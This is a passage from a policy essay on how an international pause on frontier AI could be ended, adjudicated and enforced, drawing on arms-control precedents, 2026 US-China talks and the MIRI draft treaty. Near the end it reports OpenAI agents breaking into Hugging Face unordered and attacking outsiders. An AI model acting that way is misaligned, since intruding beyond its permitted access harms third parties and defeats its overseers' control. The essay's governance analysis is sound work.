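Finke's compute cap has a milder version of the same problem. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a training run at the cap would match one that used 32 times as much compute when the cap was set. If the agreement then relaxed and raised the cap tenfold, it would allow a run equivalent to 320 times the largest one the parties had originally considered safe.

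For this reason, a pause should end in small steps. If compute has grown 100-fold during the pause and each step doubles the amount that developers may use for training, releasing all of it would take seven steps. If the parties examined the new models for 90 days after each step, as Amodei's waiting period would allow, the release would take about 21 months. With 10,000 times as much compute, it would take 14 steps and three and a half years. Quadrupling at each step would halve the number of steps, but each new model would go further beyond those already examined.

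Gradual steps also make the last-day race less attractive. A developer that had prepared in secret for the first day would gain at most one doubling before it had to stop again. If something went wrong at one step, the parties could return to the previous limit, provided they had agreed in advance on the conditions for doing so.

They would have to keep all the inspections running until the final step, though, because a country would be as tempted to cheat by using the stockpile during the release as before it. A country that skipped seven steps would use 128 times as much compute as its rivals were allowed, so the checks would matter most when governments were most likely to feel that the pause was over.

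## Who would decide?

Somebody has to judge whether a developer has met the trigger for a pause and whether an accused country has cheated. If the parties end the pause in small steps, somebody also has to judge at each step whether the newest models are safe enough to go on. An adjudicator that suits one of these decisions may be very bad at another.

One company usually holds the evidence that a trigger has been met, and it keeps improving its model while others argue. That decision has to be quick, and wrongly finding that a trigger has been met does fairly little harm if the first response is mild. The evidence of a breach is in a country that denies the accusation and controls access to the site. A ruling has to come before the secret work succeeds, and wrongly finding a breach could wreck the agreement. The decision to end a pause can take months without much harm, but it depends on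 a forecast about models that nobody has built yet.

### Six candidates

The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Adjudicator | Who appoints it | What it sees | How fast it can act | Whose interest could bend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own board and managers | Everything | Hours | Its shareholders' |
| A licensed private assessor | The developer or a government | What the developer shows it, or what the law requires | Weeks | Whoever pays it or might hire its staff |
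| A national regulator | Its government | What it can demand at home, and little abroad | Days in an emergency, months for a full review | Its own country's companies and politicians |
| A joint commission of two governments | Both governments | What each chooses to show, plus each side's intelligence | Days to meet, perhaps never to decide | The accused government's |
| An international agency with a governing board | Member governments | Inspectors' reports and members' intelligence | Months or years | Its most powerful members and their allies |
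| An expert council | Usually governments | Research, and confidential tests if it gets access | Months | The experts' employers and governments |

**The developer** knows the most and can act fastest. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before the company trains a more powerful model, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts news and commentary. Others can usually believe a developer that declares its own model too dangerous, because it loses money by doing so, but they have much less reason to believe one that profits from declaring its model safe. A developer's word might therefore be enough to stop its own work but not to restart it. If one developer could stop everyone's work, a company that had fallen behind would be tempted to do so.

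**Private assessors** could check the developer's judgement, but somebody has to pay them. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, and that one on equal pay would depend on funders who have also invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before its collapse.

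The pay problem looks solvable. Ten evaluators at each of five frontier companies, paid $400,000 each, would cost $20 million a year, which a government could collect from the companies and pay out itself. Who chooses the evaluators probably matters more. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators in and signs their contracts. Companies also hire their own auditors under the White House accord. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers choose among government-accredited verifiers but also be required to accept audits the government assigns. In the final phase of its plan, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk.

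**A national regulator** could demand evidence and stop a training run by law. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to pace their work, with little preparation. A commenter on its blog replies that no existing law allows this and that Congress would take too long to pass one. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting the government issue emergency orders, which a court would promptly review.

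In a multilateral pause, though, a national regulator works for one of the parties. If American officials found that an American company had broken the limit, they would give China grounds for complaint, and the White House could quietly discourage them from looking. National regulators would be more useful for deciding whether a trigger had been met in their own country, where they have the best access, than for judging a breach.

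**A joint commission** of the United States and China would include the two governments that matter most, and each could contribute its own intelligence. But a government accused of a violation would always hold half the votes.

**An international agency** could reduce that problem by including more countries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that a body with power over the most dangerous systems needs legitimacy beyond any one coalition, because a weapon designed with AI would threaten countries regardless of their alliances. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was meant for rivals as well as allies. But such bodies are slow to build. Ryan also notes that in 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States walked away from a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons.

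*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes an international agency that would work politically like a joint commission. A technical body would employ the experts, and an Executive Council would oversee it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also appoint the director-general and set the budget, which its members would fund.

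The director-general could act alone in an emergency, for example by lowering a compute threshold after somebody discovered a more efficient training method. But the change would last only 30 days unless the council approved it, and a developer whose government opposed the change could wait out the 30 days.

**An expert council** seems best suited to judging whether a pause can safely end, since that is mostly a scientific question. Its weakness is that governments may not accept its answer. Finke leaves the final decision to the parties because some governments might find conditions set by the new organisation alone too lax or too strict. The experts' advice would still make it harder for a government to pretend that its objection was scientific.

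### Consensus, majorities and vetoes

Consensus requires every member to agree, while majority rule requires more than half. A veto lets particular members block a decision that the others support. In the UN Security Council, for example, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. The default is what happens if the body decides nothing.

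Consensus gets harder to reach as a body grows. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, two members will agree 81% of the time, but all 35 members of a board like the IAEA's will agree only 2.5% of the time. Large bodies therefore usually need some form of voting.

If the United States and China were the only members of the deciding body, a majority vote would require both to agree, as would consensus or a mutual veto. The only choice left would be what happens by default when they disagree.

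The Chemical Weapons Convention has an unusual rule for challenge inspections. If a member demands one, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The draft AI treaty also includes challenge inspections, but each would need the consent of the whole council, so an accused member of the council could block it.

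### An unexplained load in Texas

Suppose Chinese monitors notice that a data centre in Texas has drawn steady, near-maximum power for nine days, as it would during a training run. Its owner has declared that the site's 100,000 chips only answer customers' questions, which would normally make power use rise and fall with demand. The company says it is clearing a backlog of jobs for business customers, which may be true.

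If Fithian is right that GPT-6 Astra took around 100,000 chips four to six months, the Texas chips could already have completed 5% to 7.5% of a similar run. If the argument lasts two more months, that could rise to between 38% and 58%.

The draft treaty requires **consensus to inspect**. If China complained, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If China wasn't satisfied, it could ask for a challenge inspection, but the United States could vote no. The chips would keep running, so the United States would benefit from the deadlock. An honest government might also refuse, to protect its companies' secrets, so China couldn't infer much from a refusal. China would have to accept the refusal, act on its own suspicions, or leave the treaty.

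**Majority vote.** Suppose a board of nine governments can order the inspection with five votes. The United States and its allies have four seats, China and its allies have three, and two governments are undecided. To get an inspection in the United States, China has to win over both undecided governments, so one abstention would block it. If the same odd load had appeared in China, the United States would need only one of the two. The same evidence could lead to an inspection in one country and not in the other.

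Leaving the accuser and the accused out of the vote doesn't fix this. Four of the remaining seven votes would then be enough, and China would still need the votes of both undecided governments, while the United States would need only one.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, an eight-member commission could settle the dispute with five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had one vote each, so together they could decide the matter without any other member. The process could take at most 24 days, which is much faster than an open-ended argument but was probably less reassuring to Iran.

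**Shut down unless cleared.** The site has to switch off after ten days unless the two governments agree that no violation took place. Under this rule China gains from deadlock, since it can keep American chips off by refusing to agree. The draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. If China blocked clearance after all 20, and each site had 100,000 chips and stayed off for ten days, the United States would lose 480 million chip-hours, which is more than the estimated size of the Astra run.

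A combination might be fairer. The inspection could go ahead automatically, because it does less harm than a shutdown, and the shutdown could end automatically once inspectors had seen the job records. The rules could also make the accuser switch off an equal number of its own chips while it waited, so that a frivolous complaint would hurt both sides.

### Russia's missile and Iran's centrifuges

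Three arms-control disputes show how these rules behave when a government really is under suspicion.

| Dispute | Who had to agree | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's cruise missile, under the INF Treaty | Both governments | No decision in about six years | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran's undeclared nuclear work, at the IAEA | A majority of the board | About three years | A finding against Iran in 2005, then UN sanctions |
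| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Nobody, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted | 30 days | Sanctions returned in 2025, but Russia and China rejected them |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and set up a Special Verification Commission, where either government could raise a complaint but both had to agree to settle it. In 2013 the United States told Russia it suspected that a new Russian cruise missile violated the ban, and it made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied this and complained about American launchers in Romania.

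The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again a year later, without settling whether Russia's 9M729 missile broke the treaty. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display and said it could fly 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit. Nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it, and the treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

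Favaro and Clark cite this treaty as proof that verification can work, and it did work for destroying the missiles that both sides had declared. But the treaty had no way to settle a dispute about a new missile. Russia gained from the deadlock because it could deploy the missile while the United States still kept to the treaty. Six years is also far longer than the few months a leader might have to respond in an AI pause.

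The IAEA did better than the INF commission, but it was slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the agency's inspectors reported in November 2003 that Iran had repeatedly broken its obligations. The board held off while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, and UN sanctions followed in December 2006. Majority rule let the board decide against the accused state, which the commission could never do. But most of the delay came after the inspectors had reported, so better inspections alone wouldn't have made the decision much faster.

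The board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. An adjudicator's finding can start a crisis as well as settle a dispute, which gives board members a reason to hesitate before voting for one.

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal expected Russia or China to veto any new sanctions, so they made the return of the earlier UN sanctions the default. If a participant complained of a serious violation, they would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

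Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The right to use the snapback would have expired on 18 October, which probably pushed the Europeans to decide. Russia and China called the process invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. The rule settled the outcome in the Council but couldn't make other governments enforce it.

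The Iran nuclear deal was unclear about who could trigger the snapback of UN sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but nearly all the other Security Council members said it no longer had the right. An AI agreement would have to say whether a party that has left, or has broken the terms itself, can still accuse the others.

A snapback could make it less risky to lift a pause. Suppose the parties raised the compute limit and any one of them could bring the old limit back within 30 days unless all of them voted to keep the new one. A government nervous about lifting the pause might agree, because it could change its mind. But a country falling behind could also use the snapback whenever the leader pulled ahead, so the parties would probably want to cap how often each could use it.

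### What happens if nobody decides?

The two draft schemes for ending a pause differ in what happens if the parties can't agree. Finke's pause ends after five years, whereas the draft treaty's continues, because it has no end date and both the United States and China must agree to any change.

A default of "stay paused" favours a government that fears the technology more than it fears its rival. It also tends to favour the follower, whose research capacity keeps growing in Gan's model while the leader's advantage stays frozen. Anyone secretly cheating benefits too. Within a country, it favours companies with popular models already on sale, since newcomers can't overtake them. A default of "resume" favours the country that would be ahead at the restart and companies that have stockpiled chips.

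The default affects the terms even if the parties reach a deal. Suppose, for illustration, that ending the pause on agreed terms is worth 10 in total to the United States and China, and that they split whatever they gain by agreeing.

| If the talks fail | Value of failure to the US and China | Their shares of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| The pause continues | 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 |
| The pause ends | 5 and 1 | 7 and 3 |

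In both cases, agreement adds 4 points, and each side gets half of that in addition to what it would get without a deal. Changing the default moves 3 points from China to the United States, even if the default never takes effect. Negotiators would therefore fight hard over the default clause, though it looks like a technicality.

What happens when a regulator misses a deadline also affects whether companies want it to be efficient. One proposed American framework would require the government's testing centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If companies released 30 models a year and the centre had staff to test 20, ten would go out untested, and the companies would have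 no reason to want a bigger centre. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, they would probably lobby for one, but a government could then stop a model just by underfunding the centre.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, can make people more willing to support a bold measure, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

The three decisions probably need different defaults. When a trigger is in dispute, a short automatic wait does little harm. When somebody alleges a breach, the inspection should go ahead unless most of the uninvolved parties object. When the parties disagree about ending a pause, neither continuing it nor lifting it by default seems good. The small automatic increase in the compute limit suggested earlier would give both sides a reason to negotiate.

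### Would the companies capture the regulator?

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, in which an agency that should police an industry ends up serving it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually works this way. Critics of Amodei's proposals say that frontier companies have most of the expertise, so they would write the rules, supply the staff and end up with a regulator that protects them from competitors. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere about the danger but still thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic.

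Rules can protect the leading companies even if nobody intends it. If a model with a certain capability needs a certificate, the companies that already have large safety teams will get theirs first, and The New Indian Express argues that this would freeze their current ranking. A low threshold could also favor them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative site, repeats a claim that Anthropic's sample legislation defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. The claim comes from an opponent and needs checking, but a threshold that low would put much smaller companies through the same audits as Anthropic, which Amodei says he doesn't want.

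According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

Events in 2026 suggest that companies also have a simpler option, which is to stop a regulator from being created. In May, Trump abandoned an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review the most powerful models before release. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop it. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta denied this, that the reviews would have been voluntary, and that companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

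A second attempt stalled in August. The draft order called for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company killed it by phoning Trump, because they thought it would entrench the top three labs. By September, Washington was considering two models, both run by industry, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). That month Trump said that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

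These episodes weaken the idea that AI companies would act together to capture a regulator, since OpenAI supported the May order while Meta's and xAI's leaders reportedly opposed it. The New Indian Express also argues that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them, citing the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March. But the Pentagon wouldn't be the regulator, which weakens this argument.

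Some critics would rather rely on existing law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Sacks argues that liability gives companies enough reason to be careful. But the OpenAI agents attacked outsiders, not customers who could take their business elsewhere. Courts can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Liability can supplement an adjudicator who decides when to pause, but can't replace one.

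The risk that companies will capture their assessors is a strong reason not to let them choose, pay or later hire those assessors. It is only a weak reason to have no assessors, because each company would then judge itself, with no independence at all.

An international pause would also add a check that domestic regulation lacks. Chinese inspectors have no reason to go easy on Anthropic, nor American inspectors on DeepSeek. But the two countries might share an interest in being strict with everyone else. The New Indian Express notes that India is in third place and that every tool for slowing China would slow India too. A council of only the United States and China could easily agree on rules that kept other countries behind.

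## How could governments be held to the same terms?

Any agreement to pause would have to centre on the United States and China, and neither government has agreed to slow its AI developers. During 2026 the two governments set up ways to talk about AI, but in November Washington cut back the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) traces the current talks to a summit in Beijing in May. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first round took place in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations. At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

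*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' nearly identical wording. The White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI", because Trump dislikes the older term and uses the new one for the whole technology. The difference is harmless in a press statement, but a treaty to limit superintelligence would need to define the term. The White House's usage would extend the treaty to every chatbot, while most researchers use the word for systems that don't exist yet.

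On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese article, reports that officials scheduled the next round for 27 November. The incident channel was still only an outline that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

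Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's state news agency reported more broadly that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even if both leaders keep the promise Bessent described, it limits only how armies use AI, not how fast companies improve it.

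Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has publicly complained about access to AI rather than the pace of development. In July he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has offered developing nations help with open-source models. A pause would complicate that policy too, since it would probably have to restrict the open models China wants to share.

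Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry says such measures depart from what the two leaders agreed, according to 世界新聞網's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*. Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that thinks this way will see a pause as giving up its protection.

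A pause could probably build most easily on the incident channel. To use the channel, the two governments have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. They would have to settle the same question first if they wanted an incident to trigger a pause. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Getting rivals in at the same time

A government that pauses before its rival risks the worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Treaties address this with an entry-into-force clause, which binds no government until enough of them have ratified (formally accepted) the treaty. Three treaties show how much the wording of this clause matters.

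| Treaty | Who had to ratify first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force after 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | At least 11 states that used two-thirds of the chemicals | In force after about 15 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Still not in force |

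The negotiators of the test-ban treaty wanted to be sure that no country capable of building a bomb stayed outside it. They listed the 44 countries that had joined the talks and had nuclear reactors, but this gave each one a veto over the treaty taking effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States signed, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

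The treaty had some effect, since only North Korea announced a nuclear test from 1999 to 2025. But countries could stop testing without a treaty in force because they can detect each other's explosions from far away. An AI pause would rely on inspections inside other countries, and governments are unlikely to accept these under a treaty that hasn't taken effect.

An AI agreement should therefore name as few countries as possible, and two might be enough. Copying the Montreal formula would be a mistake, because if the treaty took effect once its members held two-thirds of frontier compute, the United States could probably bring it into force alone. The top US labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as China's, so the clause would have to name China.

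The entry clause fully solves the problem of going first only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government can ratify and then cheat, and the clause does nothing to prevent that.

The delay before a treaty takes effect is a further problem. The test-ban treaty would take effect 180 days after the last required ratification. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would nearly triple in that time. A similar delay in an AI treaty would also give each developer a reason to finish its biggest run before the deadline. The parties could avoid this by stopping new runs for a few months from the day they sign, while their legislatures decide.

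The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. A year after it took effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later rules covered exports and products such as refrigerators. Non-members that could prove they were meeting the targets were exempt. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

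Members of an AI pause could similarly refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips, rent them data centres or give them access to the best models. This would probably work on the many countries that mainly want to use AI, but less well on a country that thought it could overtake the members. A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could only go on making chemicals that fewer and fewer countries would buy, whereas a country that overtook the paused countries in AI might gain far more than the trade it lost. To stop such a country, the chip ban would have to make the attempt impossible, because the loss of trade might not deter it.

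### Binding companies at home

A treaty binds governments, which then have to bind everyone else. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws that cover people on its territory and its own citizens abroad. A pause would need laws with the same reach, or a company could move its researchers to a country that hadn't joined. The pause would also have to cover rented computers. The American rules of November show that a government can at least try to control who uses chips abroad.

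In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can instead sign an agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as happened to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. China would have good reason to doubt a pause that rested on one president's signature. An ordinary law might be the best compromise. It could order American developers to stop once the president certified that China had ordered its own to stop, and it would stay in force after an election unless Congress repealed it.

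American companies could also sue to block the rules. If a judge suspended them for six months during the case, China would be pausing while the United States was not. Congress could reduce the risk by setting a short deadline for the courts to rule. Beijing could impose a pause more easily, because Chinese regulators can stop a company with much less legal process, but it would have more trouble proving that its companies had stopped.

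Governments would have to bind themselves as well as companies. A law that covered only companies would let an army or an intelligence agency do the forbidden training in its own data centre, perhaps with staff borrowed from the companies. Legislators often exempt national security from rules of this kind, but that exemption would defeat most of the purpose of a pause.

### Countries and developers a few months behind

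An American pause without China might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody made other countries stop, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If these rough estimates from 2025 are about right, a one-year pause could begin with two countries, but a ten-year pause would need nearly every country.

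Open-weight models narrow the gap. The best of them trail the best closed models by about four months, and nobody can recall the copies. When a pause began, every country could therefore download a model close to the frontier and build on it. Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so if China signed, the pause would cover them from then on.

The agreement would also need a rule about publishing model weights. A company that had finished a strong model before the pause could release its weights once the pause began, without training anything, and help followers catch up by months. A ban on publishing new weights above some capability level would prevent this, but it would hurt countries that use open models to avoid depending on an American or Chinese company. Xi has already warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". These countries would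 want something in return, as developing countries did in the ozone talks. They might accept guaranteed access to the approved models on equal terms, which would be a fairly small concession for the two leaders.

### The MIRI draft

That same 2025 paper is the fullest attempt to write all this down. It is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead and try to bring in every other country by offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

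The draft sorts training runs by number of operations. The last column compares each size with 16 H100 chips running at half their top speed.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using the models they already had.

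Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The table shows that 16 is a sensible limit, because the largest unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach the ceiling. But it could pass the lower threshold in a week without anyone noticing, so the middle row depends partly on the honesty of people with small clusters.

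Developers could train stronger models under the ceiling as methods improved. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run at the ceiling would after two years match one nine times as large that used the older methods, which is more than twice the size of DeepSeek-R1's. A single advance can also bring a large saving. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade the checks. It would still allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but would limit medium-sized runs to approved methods.

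A staged version would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency, then add restrictions as governments became more worried. The incident channel of September 2026 looks like an early step, though neither government has described it as leading to a limit.

MIRI's team admits that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, exposing secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and surrendering the American lead. Surrendering that lead is the hardest of these to reconcile with Bessent's position. The team also accepts that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. It argues that a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade a government, which is a strong argument if the government believes the 10% figure.

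Some critics worry that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters reply that racing is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power and answer to nobody. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance all that time and get little in return.

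Another objection is that the draft leaves the chips in place, so a country that broke out of the agreement could move quickly. If every country had dismantled its chips and factories, a breakout might take a decade or more. MIRI's team chose the milder rule so that people could keep using AI, and relies on inspections to catch a breakout early.

Anyone who revived the draft would probably also have to add rules on how models are used. Its rules focus on training because its drafters wanted to stop before any model could do much of the work of AI research, but Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, by the company's own count.

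### What would happen to a cheat?

To deter cheating, a response has to be one that other governments would actually carry out, and it has to take effect within the response window, which shrinks as a pause goes on.

The simplest response to a breach is to resume development. A country needs no outside permission to do this, and could do it within a month or two if it has kept its researchers and data centres together. International law mostly supports this. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. Arms-control agreements are the standard example. But a party normally has to notify the others and wait three months, except in urgent cases. An AI treaty should define those cases in advance, or the violator's lawyers will spend the three months disputing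 whether the breach is urgent.

The threat is less believable when the breach is small. Few governments would restart a dangerous race because a rival had trained one model slightly over the limit, and the rival would know it. A smaller threat could be more believable. If inspectors found a run at twice the limit, the other governments could allow themselves runs of the same size and then freeze again, which would remove the cheat's relative gain. But this would increase the danger for everyone, and a government that disliked the limit might break it on purpose to get it raised.

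Sanctions can start quickly when governments agree. The UN Security Council imposed them on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. But Iraq stayed in Kuwait for almost seven months, until an army drove it out, and a breakout in AI could be over in less time. The Security Council couldn't sanction the United States or China, since both have vetoes, so they would have to sanction each other.

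The United States and China can each hurt the other through trade. On 24 November, a few days after the American chip rules, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. It could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the pause lapse, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Both governments hesitate to use such measures because they want to keep the trade truce. The threat of sanctions between them is therefore doubtful for small breaches, although a government that feared losing its security would probably accept the damage. Sanctions are a more convincing threat against a third country that depends on trade with both.

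Cutting off a cheat's supply of new chips would leave it with the chips it already has. Suppose a secret project would take six months if compute grew and sped up research as Gan assumes. If the others stopped all new chips from reaching the cheat on the first day, the project would take just over seven months. A cut-off after three months would delay it by much less.

Rented chips are different, since the owner of a data centre can lock out a customer in minutes. Before the November rules, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would be renting nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027, with another 7% coming from smuggling. Losing a third of its compute at once would slow a country's research by about 18%, again on Gan's assumptions. But the United States has already restricted this renting, so it can no longer use the restriction as a threat. It could only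 offer to lift it in return for compliance.

Each cut-off also weakens the next. The November curbs have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but Alibaba is now training its next flagship model on its own chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The threat of another cut-off will still matter for a while if Chinese chips are many years behind, as Bessent thinks they probably are.

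A cut-off would be much faster if it could stop chips that a country already owned, as in Plan A or the shared digital keys that Finke mentions. It would work within days and do little harm to the government using it, which makes the threat believable. But it would be tempting to use in an ordinary trade dispute, and nobody has built such a system yet.

The most drastic response is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government could begin by interfering covertly with a training run, go on to cyberattacks on the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. This threat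 should deter rivals from making the attempt. The paper recommends that governments make these steps clear to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities.

The idea has an advantage for a pause because it doesn't need a court, a vote or the violator's consent, so it could deter even a government that had never signed anything. But the most believable steps are also the weakest. A covert cyberattack on a training run is quite plausible between nuclear powers. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges before researchers exposed it in 2010. It took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the machines within about a year. A delay of some months might be enough to preserve the response window, but only if the attacker had already broken into the right data centre.

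Bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would do more damage, but it might start a war with a nuclear-armed country. A leader would have to be very sure that the data centre was about to produce something worse than the war. The rival would know that such certainty is unlikely, and might train the model anyway. Timing matters even more for bombing than for the other responses, because once a training run has finished, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a pocket-sized drive, and destroying the building would achieve little.

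A covert attack also can't deter a target that doesn't know it is possible, but if a government explains what it can do, the target will look for the weakness and fix it. This was less of a problem for Cold War missiles, because announcing a missile submarine doesn't disarm it. The target could also spread its training over many smaller sites.

Sabotage could also be hard to recognise. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese data centre during a pause, Beijing might reasonably conclude that Washington was attacking it. The channel that the two governments announced in September would then be valuable, if the person answering had the authority to respond and evidence that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

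### Leaving lawfully

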